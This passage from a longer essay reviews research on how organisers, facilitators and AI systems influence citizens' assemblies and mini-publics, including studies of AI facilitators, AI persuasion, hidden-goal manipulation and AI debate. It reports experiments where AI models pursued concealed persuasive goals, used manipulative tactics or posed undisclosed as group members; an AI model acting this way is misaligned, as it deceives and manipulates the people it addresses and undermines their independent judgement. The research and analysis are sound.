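Ireland is a useful case because the state repeatedly commissions citizens' assemblies and sometimes acts on their results. In 2023 the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, asked the Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use what the state could do to significantly reduce the harms of illicit drug use. The assembly's report records six weekend meetings between April and October. The wording of the question makes it easier for members to argue that criminal penalties cause much of the harm than to argue that adults should be free to take risks with their own health, because the second argument is not about reducing harm.

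Bacchi (2024), in *Citizens assemblies and WPR some thoughts*, argues that any question set in advance presumes what the problem is, and that the recommendations will reflect that presumption. Her method of policy analysis, "What's the Problem Represented to be?", involves asking what a proposed solution takes for granted. She cites research in which Loughnane and Edwards raise the same issue about the agenda of an Irish assembly. An earlier Irish assembly considered climate change under the title "Making Ireland a Leader in Tackling Climate Change". Members could argue about how to lead, but anyone who thought a small country should wait for larger ones had to dispute the title first.

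This argument identifies an assumption but not how much it changes the result. To show that the title moved the climate recommendations, a researcher would need to compare them with those of a similar group that worked under a different title, such as "What share of the climate effort should Ireland bear?"

Politicians have reasons to shape these questions. *Strategic Motivations and Normative Objectives* (Saintraint and Suiter, 2024) traces the idea of Irish assemblies to the run-up to the 2011 general election and considers politicians' strategic and principled reasons for supporting them. Elsewhere, Saintraint describes critics who worry that relying on civil servants makes each assembly repeat the habits of the last. The organisers have since made some changes, including site visits and an advisory group of people with direct experience of the issue, alongside the experts.

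Saintraint and Suiter's *Beyond Issue Selection* examines control by politicians and officials after the subject is chosen as well as before. It uses surveys from Irish assemblies held between 2012 and 2023 to study how participants perceived the setting and management of the agenda. Such surveys can show at which stages members felt constrained, but they are less likely to detect constraints that members did not notice, like the hidden purpose of the subcommittees in Plott and Merlob's experiments. Hamilton's student thesis on the Irish assembly's climate work, based on 17 interviews with members and others involved, also reported that agenda-setting was evident. This is even weaker evidence of an effect on the recommendations, since people can describe pressure they felt but cannot know what they would have decided without it.

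### Expert presentations and the discussion afterwards

The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 provides better data on the information given to members, because its organisers broadcast the experts' presentations and the question sessions. Its 99 citizen members heard several experts, discussed the presentations privately in small groups, and then put questions to the speakers. *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy* analyses more than 380,000 words from 64 presentations, 24 question sessions and 19 other items.

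The researchers used topic models, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each speech concerns each group. On abortion, for example, they identified ten topics, including human rights, mental health and travelling abroad for a termination. They found that a topic took up more of a question session when experts had spent more time on it just before, and that this relationship was strongest when a speaker concentrated on a single topic. Topics from previous question sessions did not carry over in the same way. The researchers conclude that experts structure the later discussion without dominating it.

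The same study found that the assembly took up topics less when a woman had presented them. An organiser could therefore give both sides equal time and still give one an advantage through the choice of speakers.

These results are all correlations, and members would naturally ask a speaker on pensions about pensions, whatever they thought of the talk. The sessions also included the experts' answers, so some of the continuity may come from speakers returning to their own subjects. The small-group discussions, where members were most likely to raise something the experts had ignored, were not recorded. To justify using the question sessions as a substitute, the researchers checked four of them and found that 63 of 69 answers directly addressed the question. This shows that the experts were responsive, but the questions may still have left out some of what members had discussed.

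Members could also spend an hour discussing pensions and still reject everything the pensions expert proposed. Lala Muradova and colleagues looked more directly at outcomes in their research on the Irish assembly's climate work. They found that members were more likely to adopt a proposal if several speakers had mentioned it and the speakers had communicated well. An organiser might exploit this by inviting three people who favour the same policy. But the experts may have repeated a proposal because it was good, and members could have adopted it for the same reason. Later work by van Beek and colleagues on the same assembly suggests that the way organisers presented expertise widened the range of policies under consideration but narrowed the discussion of values.

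In mini-publics on measures against Covid-19, Leino and colleagues found that the experts' academic fields had no influence on how opinions changed. But this was a case study in which experts from different fields may have agreed on much of the advice, so the choice of experts could still matter when speakers disagree.

Much of the effect of information may come before members start talking. In a 2003 study of an Australian citizens' jury, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer concluded that most of the change in opinion came during the information phase, when people were mainly listening and reflecting. They called this "deliberation within". One small jury cannot establish that the pattern is general, but if it is, an organiser who controls the briefing has already had most of her influence when the facilitated discussion begins.

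### Staff as teachers in British Columbia

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked an assembly of 160 citizens to consider how elections should turn votes into seats. Few people have firm opinions on electoral systems, and the members spent weekends learning about them from academic staff before holding public hearings and deliberating. They voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, under which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several representatives.

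Amy Lang, a sociologist who studied the assembly, examined how much its staff and experts influenced members and how far members remained autonomous. Pfeffer cites her conclusion that members may need a constrained agenda to deliberate well and reach a decision. There are dozens of possible electoral systems, each with variations in district size, ballot layout and counting method, so someone had to sort them into a few families and explain the differences. Members had little basis for proposing a different classification.

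The staff could therefore have had great influence without favouring any particular system. A course built around the link between voters and their local representative would make some systems look attractive, while one built around proportionality would favour others. Ontario convened a similar assembly in 2006, with different staff, and its members reached a different conclusion, recommending a mixed system with both local representatives and party lists. But the two assemblies also had different members, party politics and public hearings, so nobody can separate the effect of the teaching from the rest. Lang's close reading of one case is valuable for showing where staff could exert influence, but it cannot establish what another curriculum would have produced.

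### Experiments that vary the brief

Few experiments appear to give comparable mini-publics different briefing materials. Many studies instead compare participants' answers with their own earlier ones, or with those of people who received no information.

*Beyond Debate*, by the American research organisation Public Agenda, comes closer to what is needed. It compared presenting an issue to discussion groups as a range of approaches, in terms people could relate to, with presenting it as the two-sided debate familiar from the media. The hypothesis was that the wider range would lead to more civil, interesting and productive conversations. This question is useful to anyone writing a kit, but it concerns the quality of the conversation. Two groups could talk equally well and still recommend opposite policies because of what their kits left out.

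A direct test of how briefing materials affect conclusions would put the same question to panels drawn from the same population and randomly assign each panel a brief. Separate teams would write the briefs independently, and each brief would be vetted as in Deliberative Polls. Each brief would need to go to several panels, since panels with identical materials may still disagree. The test is whether panels with different briefs differ more than panels with the same one. Facilitators would have to rotate among the briefs so that their influence could be separated from that of the materials.

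If honest writers each prepared a brief independently, the experimenters could measure how much the conclusion depends on the choice of writer. A determined organiser might shift the conclusion further. To estimate how far, the experimenters would also have to ask one team to win support for a flat road charge and another to win support for no charge, both under the same rules on accuracy and balance.

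## How much facilitators, human and AI, change what groups decide

Every table on the road-charging panel gets the same kit, while a human facilitator works with only one or two tables. But she can respond to what members say. She might ask a follow-up question whenever someone mentions asthma and change the subject whenever someone mentions the cleaners, and no document would record it. To measure this kind of influence, researchers have to assign facilitators to groups at random, because otherwise the groups might already differ. In some of the few studies that have done this, facilitators influenced groups a good deal, and in one they apparently had no effect.

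### Discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

In 2004 São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state expecting income from oil, held a national forum on its economic priorities with help from the United Nations Development Programme. Citizens met in 148 groups at 56 sites. Civil society figures and public officials led the discussions, some in more than one group, and the organisers assigned them to groups at random. Macartan Humphreys, William Masters and Martin Sandbu analysed the results in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (2006).

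Their method compares groups that had the same leader with groups that had different ones. Suppose two leaders each run three groups. The share of members who want to spend the oil money on roads is 60, 70 and 80 per cent in the first leader's groups, and 30, 40 and 50 per cent in the second's. The overall average is 55, and the leaders' averages are 70 and 40. Squaring each group's deviation from 55 and adding up the results gives 1,750. Doing the same with each group's figure replaced by its leader's average gives 1,350, so the leaders account for 77 per cent of the variation. In São Tomé, leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation on many questions.

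Leaders can account for a share that large without moving people very far. Suppose individual opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points and groups have 20 members. Most individual differences cancel out within a group, so chance differences in membership give group averages a standard deviation of only 6.7 points. If leaders also shift their groups by amounts with a standard deviation of 5 points, those shifts account for 36 per cent of the variation between groups but under 3 per cent of the variation between individuals. With many leaders pushing in different directions, the effect on the national result would be smaller still.

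Leaders would also account for some of the variation if they had no influence, because the averages of a few groups differ by chance. If each leader had run three of the 148 groups, chance alone would make leaders account for about a third of the variation, and if each had run ten, about a tenth. Their share is evidence of influence only to the extent that it exceeds what chance would produce.

Humphreys and colleagues' second piece of evidence was that group opinions moved toward the leaders' own preferences. But they recorded those preferences a week after the discussions, when the groups might already have influenced the leaders. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, consider this unlikely, because the leaders would have to be both highly influential and easily swayed. Kosuke Imai and Teppei Yamamoto took the problem more seriously, and showed in 2010 that an analysis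 that ignores this type of error may considerably overestimate the leaders' effect.

The experimenters also could not tell from random assignment which of a leader's characteristics mattered, because they did not vary opinion, job, age or manner of speaking separately. A leader who wanted roads might have argued for them, called on members who agreed, or summed up the discussion in a way that favoured roads. The results would look much the same in each case, although only arguing might involve giving anyone a reason.

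### Moderators who argued for the unpopular option

Experimenters can isolate the effect of a moderator's opinion by also assigning the opinion at random. Spada and Vreeland did this in 2007 with 107 students on an introductory politics course at Yale. The students, who did not know they were in an experiment, voted on their own course requirements, and the majority's decision bound the class.

The students first chose between writing three short papers and writing one short and one long. They then chose between a single exam on the whole course and a mid-term followed by a final on the rest. They discussed each choice for 15 minutes, mostly in groups of four or five, and voted by secret ballot. Graduate students moderated. Some kept to a neutral script, while others made a short statement in favour of one option at the beginning, middle and end. These partisan moderators could also nod or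 shake their heads, but could not otherwise join in. A moderator arguing for the long paper would say, for instance, that three papers need three ideas, and that coming up with ideas is the hardest part.

With neutral moderators, 83 per cent of students voted for three short papers. When the moderator argued for the long paper, support for the short ones fell by 20.5 percentage points. In the second vote, 94 per cent of students with neutral moderators wanted the mid-term and final, and support fell by 19.8 points when the moderator opposed that option. Both options had enough support to keep their majorities, but on the road-charging panel, a shift of 20 points would turn the 60–40 majority for some kind of charge into a 60–40 majority against.

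The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 32 students heard a moderator argue for the long paper, so 20 points amounts to six or seven votes. The reported statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 37 points. The true range is probably wider, because this one assumes that students voted independently. Spada and Vreeland defend that assumption on the ground that they formed the groups at random, but members of a group also hear each other's arguments, so their votes may be correlated. When Spada and Vreeland controlled for students' earlier preferences and several other factors, the estimate for the first vote rose to 57 points.

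The experiment also could not show how much of the effect was improper, because the moderators combined an endorsement with an argument. A student who realised that three papers would need three ideas may have had a good reason to switch. An experimenter could test how much the moderator's position added by having an ordinary group member make the same remarks. If the votes moved less, the difference would be due to the authority of running the discussion.

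Spada and Vreeland also required some groups to give everyone a turn before anyone could speak twice. In the first vote, this rule raised support for the less popular option by 17 points, nearly as much as a moderator who argued for it. The rule made no significant difference in the second vote, perhaps because so few students had started out in the minority. If the first result was not a fluke, a facilitator could move votes substantially through a rule that seems fair.

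Students may be easier to persuade than other adults, and they may have treated graduate students as experts. But they understood the choices and cared about them, which usually makes people harder to sway. The moderators complained of feeling paralysed by their scripts. Real facilitators can do far more. In 2009, Spada observed the weekly meetings of the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help to allocate city money. Moderators there interrupted, shouted, and warned participants that anyone who criticised the city government would get no funding for their projects.

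### A Deliberative Poll that found no facilitator effects

Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, report very different results from Tanzania. The country had discovered natural gas worth roughly 15 times its annual output, and the researchers wanted to know how ordinary people would use the money. They surveyed about 2,000 adults across 20 districts and showed 702 of them a half-hour video on the main policy options. They then invited 401 of the viewers to a two-day Deliberative Poll in Dar es Salaam in April 2015, and 370 came.

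Participants discussed the options in 25 groups of about 15 and questioned panels of experts. The researchers assigned members and facilitators to groups at random, and reshuffled the groups halfway through. They told the facilitators never to express an opinion and to encourage people to speak. No group had to vote or agree on anything. Interviewers telephoned the participants over the following weeks to ask for their views again.

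Sandefur and colleagues tested whether facilitators steered their groups by checking whether members moved towards their facilitator's initial views. They found no such association. They also asked the facilitators to describe what their groups thought, and the descriptions did not lean towards the facilitators' own preferences. Groups also did not move towards the views of their initial majority, their male members or any identifiable social class. The published version, *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (2022), again reports no evidence of facilitator effects. James Fishkin, who devised the format, co-wrote the paper.

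Participants became more willing to sell gas abroad instead of using it for cheap energy at home, and less willing to pay the revenue directly to households. Both shifts were about 0.3 standard deviations. The video alone had no significant effect on any of the five policy indices. Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation, rather than information, caused the changes.

The comparison cannot show that much, because the event also gave participants information. They spent two days hearing experts answer questions, and their scores on a quiz about gas rose by more than 0.3 standard deviations, against 0.13 for people who only saw the video. The study therefore compares a short video with a much longer period of learning and discussion. It is good evidence that a half-hour video cannot replace a Deliberative Poll, but it does not contradict Goodin and Niemeyer's finding that most change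 on their citizens' jury came while members were listening and reflecting.

The evidence on facilitators is more persuasive, though with 25 groups a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. Because the groups were reshuffled, many participants spent only half their time with any one facilitator, which may have reduced each facilitator's influence but also made it harder to detect.

Another limit is that the test can only detect differences between facilitators. If they all pushed the same way, members at every table would move together and the test would miss it. In the Yale experiment, for example, Spada and Vreeland found no differences between individual moderators, although partisan scripts had moved votes by 20 points. In Tanzania, all the facilitators had the same instructions, and every participant heard from the same panels of experts. Participants moved closer to the view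 of the Tanzanian policy elite on direct payments to households, which most of the elite opposed. They may have heard convincing arguments against the payments, or the presentation may have favoured the elite's view. Comparing facilitators would not show which explanation is right.

### What may explain the different results

The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| | São Tomé and Príncipe | Yale | Tanzania |
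|---|---|---|---|
| Who led the groups | Civil society figures and officials | Graduate students | Facilitators told to stay passive |
| Did they voice opinions? | The experiment did not control this | Some did, from a script | Under instructions not to |
| How people gave their views | Group responses | Secret ballot | Individual interviews |
| When | At the forum | Minutes after the last statement | Weeks after the event |
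| Facilitator effect | Over a third of the variation on many questions | About 20 points towards the unpopular option | None detected |

The studies' results most likely differ because some facilitators voiced an opinion and others did not. This is the only one of these features that any of the studies assigned at random, and it clearly mattered at Yale. Spada and Vreeland also cite a comparison of passive and active moderators by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues. None of these moderators gave their own views, and the two styles led to no robust differences in participants' opinions. An active facilitator who asks many questions may therefore have less effect than a quiet one who says what she would do.

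A facilitator's lack of personal interest does little to protect a group if she still says what she thinks. The Yale moderators had nothing to gain from a class voting for longer papers, yet a few scripted remarks from them moved votes. Stakes may still matter because they give facilitators a motive to steer. In São Tomé, the officials and civil society leaders had to live with the country's decisions about its oil money, and some may have cared a good deal about the answer.

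The effect of training is harder to assess. The Tanzanian facilitators learned to stay in the background, and this may well have worked. But shared training or a shared script also makes facilitators more alike, which reduces the differences that researchers look for even if it does nothing to reduce a bias the facilitators have in common.

How group members give their answers probably matters too. When they answer privately, as in Tanzania, a leader can't decide for them when the group has agreed. But the Yale students also voted in secret, and their moderators still influenced what the students wanted.

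Timing could also explain some of the difference. The Yale moderators made their final statement just before the vote, but the Tanzanian interviews took place weeks later. A facilitator's influence may fade over that time, as the framing effect did in Druckman and Nelson's experiment.

A facilitator who keeps her opinions to herself may still have a preference about how the discussion should end. Groups in laboratory experiments often become more extreme as they talk, while groups in Deliberative Polls generally do not. Spada and Vreeland suggest that moderators might be responsible for the difference, since laboratory groups usually have none. Professional moderators often have a background in conflict resolution and want participants to enjoy the event, so they may encourage compromise without meaning to. If so, 14 facilitators who never mentioned road charging could all help the flat charge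 because it lies between the other two options, and comparing their tables would not reveal the effect.

### AI facilitators in live discussions

Discussions at different tables are more likely to be influenced in the same way when one AI system runs them all. Some systems, such as the Habermas Machine, work on written statements between rounds of discussion. Others take part while people are talking, and researchers have begun testing these in controlled experiments.

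In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Mohammed Alsobay and colleagues asked groups of five to choose a city to host a sporting event. Each member knew some facts that the others did not, and the group could identify the best city only by pooling them, a setup known as a hidden profile. Some groups had no facilitator, some received a single message reminding them to share information, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, as facilitator.

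The AI facilitator got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing out the members who were contributing least. But neither the human nor the AI facilitator significantly improved the final choice. Evidently, groups do not always use what their quieter members tell them. The task had a correct answer, so the experiment measured whether facilitators helped groups to find it. For a question with no correct answer, such as road charging, it is more useful to know whether facilitators push groups in a particular direction.

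In the Google DeepMind study *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide donations among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. In each of three rounds, participants saw three charities, wrote down how they would split the budget, discussed it by text for five minutes and then gave a final split. The researchers gave more weight to groups whose members ended up closer together, and told participants so.

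The first study, with 204 participants, compared facilitators based on three language models. The second, with 675, compared two kinds of AI facilitator with having none. About 3 per cent of people took part twice. One facilitator in the second study summarised what people had said and pointed out where they agreed. The other, which the researchers called principles-based, watched for problems such as one person dominating or a group agreeing without giving reasons, and tried to correct them. Both facilitators used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own.

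| Average per discussion | No facilitator | Summarising AI | Principles-based AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before, out of 100 | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Agreement after, out of 100 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Words written by the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words written by the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| "I felt heard and understood", out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly changed how much agreement increased. Agreement had little room to rise, because more than half of the discussions without a facilitator already ended in perfect agreement. The principles-based AI also intervened most often to slow down groups that it judged had agreed too quickly, so a smaller rise in agreement does not mean that it failed.

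The facilitators did affect where the money went. Participants allocated 5.5 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women with the principles-based AI than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising AI. An equal split would give each charity about 33 per cent, so the larger shift is about a sixth of an equal share. Parisi and colleagues call this algorithmic steering. Nobody had asked either system to disfavour the fund, so in the terms used for the road-charging panel, this is influence without manipulation.

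Parisi and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory because they had planned the study to measure agreement. Nine charities and two facilitators gave 18 possible comparisons, and about one in 20 such comparisons will look significant by chance. The result for the women's fund was stronger. The reported chance of seeing such a large difference if the facilitators had no effect was less than one in 1,000, which would survive a correction for 18 comparisons. But if the test treated each group member as a separate observation, it would exaggerate the evidence, because three people who have just agreed on a split are closer to one observation than to three. The result needs to be repeated in a study where the researchers name the charity in advance.

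The cause of the shift is uncertain too. Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the AI often repeated splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones. An unusual proposal may look more legitimate once a facilitator has restated it, and the group may then bargain around that figure. The shifts tended to be larger for charities on which unfacilitated groups varied more, which fits this account. But the summarising AI, whose main job was repetition, changed the allocation to the women's fund less than the principles-based AI did. Asking a group to justify a quick agreement may also change which charities do well, since some causes are easier to defend in a five-minute chat than others.

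Most participants nonetheless preferred having an AI facilitator, and those who cared most about the allocations were the least likely to choose the unfacilitated discussion. Many said that the AI had made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts do not support this. People's turns were about as unevenly distributed with an AI as without one, and the summarising AI wrote more words than the three participants combined. Participants also felt no more heard after rounds with an AI than after rounds without a facilitator. As in Plott and Merlob's experiments, participants' approval of the process did not show that their decisions were free of influence.

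The study's five-minute chats among three strangers were very different from several weekends on a panel. Longer discussions would give members time to notice a pattern in the AI's interventions and object, but would also give the AI many more chances to intervene. The participants had little reason to disagree strongly, and the AI facilitators ran on quick, lightweight models with fairly simple instructions. The study had no human facilitator for comparison, so it does not show that an AI steers groups more than a person would. The 20 points at Yale are not a fair benchmark, because the moderators there were arguing for an option, while these systems were supposed to be neutral.

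An organiser could still exploit small shifts like these by trying many sets of neutral-sounding instructions on test groups and keeping whichever moved money in the direction she wanted. People who read the chosen instructions might not see anything wrong with them. Unlike the separate biases of human facilitators assigned at random, a shift caused by a single AI would not average out across tables. A shift of 5.5 percentage points in the allocation of the £90 million in road-charging revenue would move about £5 million.

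## Whether participants can withstand a persuasive AI

An organiser could also give the road-charging panel an AI adviser with instructions to win support for one option, such as the flat charge. The facilitators Parisi and colleagues tested had no such instructions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how well people would resist such an adviser. It reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, and analyses 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

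### Debaters, canvassers and AI

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on scales from 0 to 100. A website then paired them at random with a person or an AI system, without telling them which, and the two exchanged written messages for a median of 14 minutes. The AI was one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and was instructed to persuade by giving information. Participants then rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

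The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders to compare with the AI. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers to find the most persuasive. They recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the proposals. They hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The top performer in each group won £1,000, except among the random workers.

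| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift against control, points | AI's lead over them, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
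| Elite debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders reached the AI's average of 13.9 points. The AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among participants who were already fairly knowledgeable about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The weeks of learning in a mini-public might therefore help participants resist persuasion a little, although nobody in these experiments studied the issue first.

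Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, 16.5 percentage points more than after talking to a human persuader. If the same gap held on the road-charging panel, an AI arguing against charging would convert about ten more of the 60 supporters than a human would, and a lobby needs to win over 11 of them to overturn the majority.

The effects had faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A panel would usually vote much sooner, and the study has no measurements from the months in between.

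In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence, though the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is fairly secure. The bonus was small, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. But the experiment shows that the AI could change how people used money as well as how they answered a survey.

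### More information in less time

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much these differences mattered in two ways.

They first tried to make the human debaters more persuasive. The returning debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made about 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

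The researchers also slowed the AI down, so that it wrote about 55 words at a time and took 92 seconds to reply. Its lead over the coached debaters then disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. In a 14-minute conversation with 37 claims, a participant has about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read it and reply. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

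This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from speed and volume, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers randomized speed and length, not the number of claims, and a slower AI also gives people more time to think of objections. The coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation yet tied with a restricted AI that made 12, so they must have had some other strength that made up the difference.

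Raising more points than others is especially useful in a deliberation, because a panel can discuss only what somebody has raised. Suppose an AI adviser makes 37 points about traffic, prices and cameras, while a representative of the hospital cleaners makes three. Members could spend the whole afternoon weighing the adviser's points fairly and hardly reach what cleaners pay to get to a night shift. The adviser would have set much of the agenda without choosing the question or the order of the votes. Human experts may have a similar effect, since members of the Irish assembly spent more of their question sessions on topics the experts had just discussed at length.

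### Whether the persuasive claims are true

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract each persuader's factual claims and check them against web searches. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants felt they had learned as much from them. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so how well a panel was protected from false claims would depend heavily on who chose the model.

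Making a model more persuasive may also make it less truthful. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes an earlier study of almost 77,000 people in Britain, in which the most effective ways to make models more persuasive were telling them to include as many facts as possible and training them specifically to persuade. The more persuasive models were less accurate. As Goodhart's law would suggest, a long list of facts is a poorer sign of a strong case when a system produces those facts for their effect on the listener.

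A mini-public has defences that these participants lacked, including rival experts and time between sessions to look things up. No published experiment appears to have tested whether time to check claims reduces an AI's influence. Checking 37 claims at ten minutes each would take one member about six hours, but a table of seven could split the work and finish within an hour. They would need a written record of the claims to do this, and they would still have to work out what the adviser had left out.

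### Persuasion without manipulative tactics

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion has a transparent goal and offers evidence and reasons that the listener can scrutinise. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The researchers count manipulation as a harm even when it fails to change the listener's mind.

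The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Two versions of the AI had a hidden goal. One was told to use manipulative tactics, and the other was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

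A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of the first version's replies and 8.8 per cent of the second's, but the extra tactics made no significant difference to the policy results. Both versions did better than the cards at strengthening people's views and getting them to sign a petition. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and attacks on other groups with more. Instructions to manipulate did help on some measures in the finance and health tasks. Results in India often differed from those in the other two countries.

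For the road-charging panel, this suggests that banning an AI adviser from frightening or shaming members might remove little of its influence, and might not even stop the manipulation. More than nine-tenths of the replies from the second version of the AI contained none of the eight tactics, but it was still pursuing a goal it had to conceal, which does not meet the researchers' own description of rational persuasion. An organiser could therefore show an auditor a transcript free of these tactics from an adviser that was still manipulating members.

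Warning people that an AI may have a hidden goal seems to help them resist persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with an AI that was trying to change their views. A randomly chosen group first read a short warning that such systems can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48 per cent, or about two points on a 100-point scale. Revealing which side the AI would argue for made no significant further difference. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, so people may need to be told that a message is meant to persuade them as well as that an AI wrote it.

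The warning leaves about half the effect in place, and it may also lead people to discount accurate and balanced advice. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in participants' general trust in AI, but they did not test how people responded to such advice. Resisting persuasion does not in itself help a panel. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), an exploratory study of 336 people, suggests that chatbots convince moderate and open-minded people most easily, while people with more extreme views may become entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them, so the members who best withstand an AI adviser might be those who deliberate least.

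### When other people are in the conversation

Nearly all of these experiments involve one person exchanging text with one AI. On a panel, another member could dispute the AI's claim, or several could repeat it until it seemed obvious. No published experiment appears to have placed an AI with a persuasive goal among several people discussing a policy. The closest studies each cover part of that situation.

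An online panel could not rely on its members to notice an AI participant. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put undisclosed AI agents into three-member text groups that worked on analytical, creative and ethical tasks. The 786 participants identified AI teammates as AI 32 per cent of the time, and mistook human teammates for AI 28 per cent of the time. They relied on poor clues, such as quick replies. Software could accurately distinguish AI from human participants using the conversations, so an organiser would have a better chance of detecting AI participants than the members would.

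*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how agreement changes as the number of AI members in a group grows. Players repeatedly described the same abstract shape, each time with a random partner, and saw how closely their descriptions matched. When one in eight players was an AI agent, agreement was 8 per cent higher than in all-human groups, and the agents moved towards the humans' descriptions. When a third were agents, agreement fell by 23 per cent, yet the agents supplied 61 per cent of the words in the group's final vocabulary. When three-quarters were agents, agreement was strong again, but the humans had moved from likening the shape to a sitting rabbit towards the agents' lists of triangles and squares.

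The agents had an advantage because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less. Naming a shape does not require anyone to give up a belief or an interest, so people might be less willing to yield over road charging. Still, the game shows that a group can reach strong agreement even when one faction has supplied nearly all the content.

An AI can also influence a discussion it never joins. According to *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people who first talked to a chatbot that opposed their view were more likely to shift their stance in a later discussion with other people, even though they trusted that chatbot less. If panel members prepare at home with a chatbot, it may still influence them when they deliberate together.

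### Two AIs on opposite sides

An organiser could try to balance one AI adviser with another. In 2018, alignment researchers proposed a version of this, called "debate", as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can withstand a persuasive AI, using 507 human judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41 to 58 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was false half the time, the share went from 51 to 49 per cent, a difference that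 could be due to chance.

Opposition apparently helped, but the people who read debates had started with lower accuracy and had more room to improve. After reading the debates, they were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. Their improvement on related questions the debate had not covered was too small to distinguish from chance. Combining several people's judgements by weighted vote gave the best result, 65 per cent accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that human judges were right about 70 per cent of the time after an AI debate on contested factual claims.

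All these questions had correct answers. In a debate about road charging, whoever chose the two positions would still control the agenda. One AI arguing for a flat charge and another for a charge per mile could correct each other's figures without either mentioning that the panel might reject charging altogether.

### Delegates who deliberate for people

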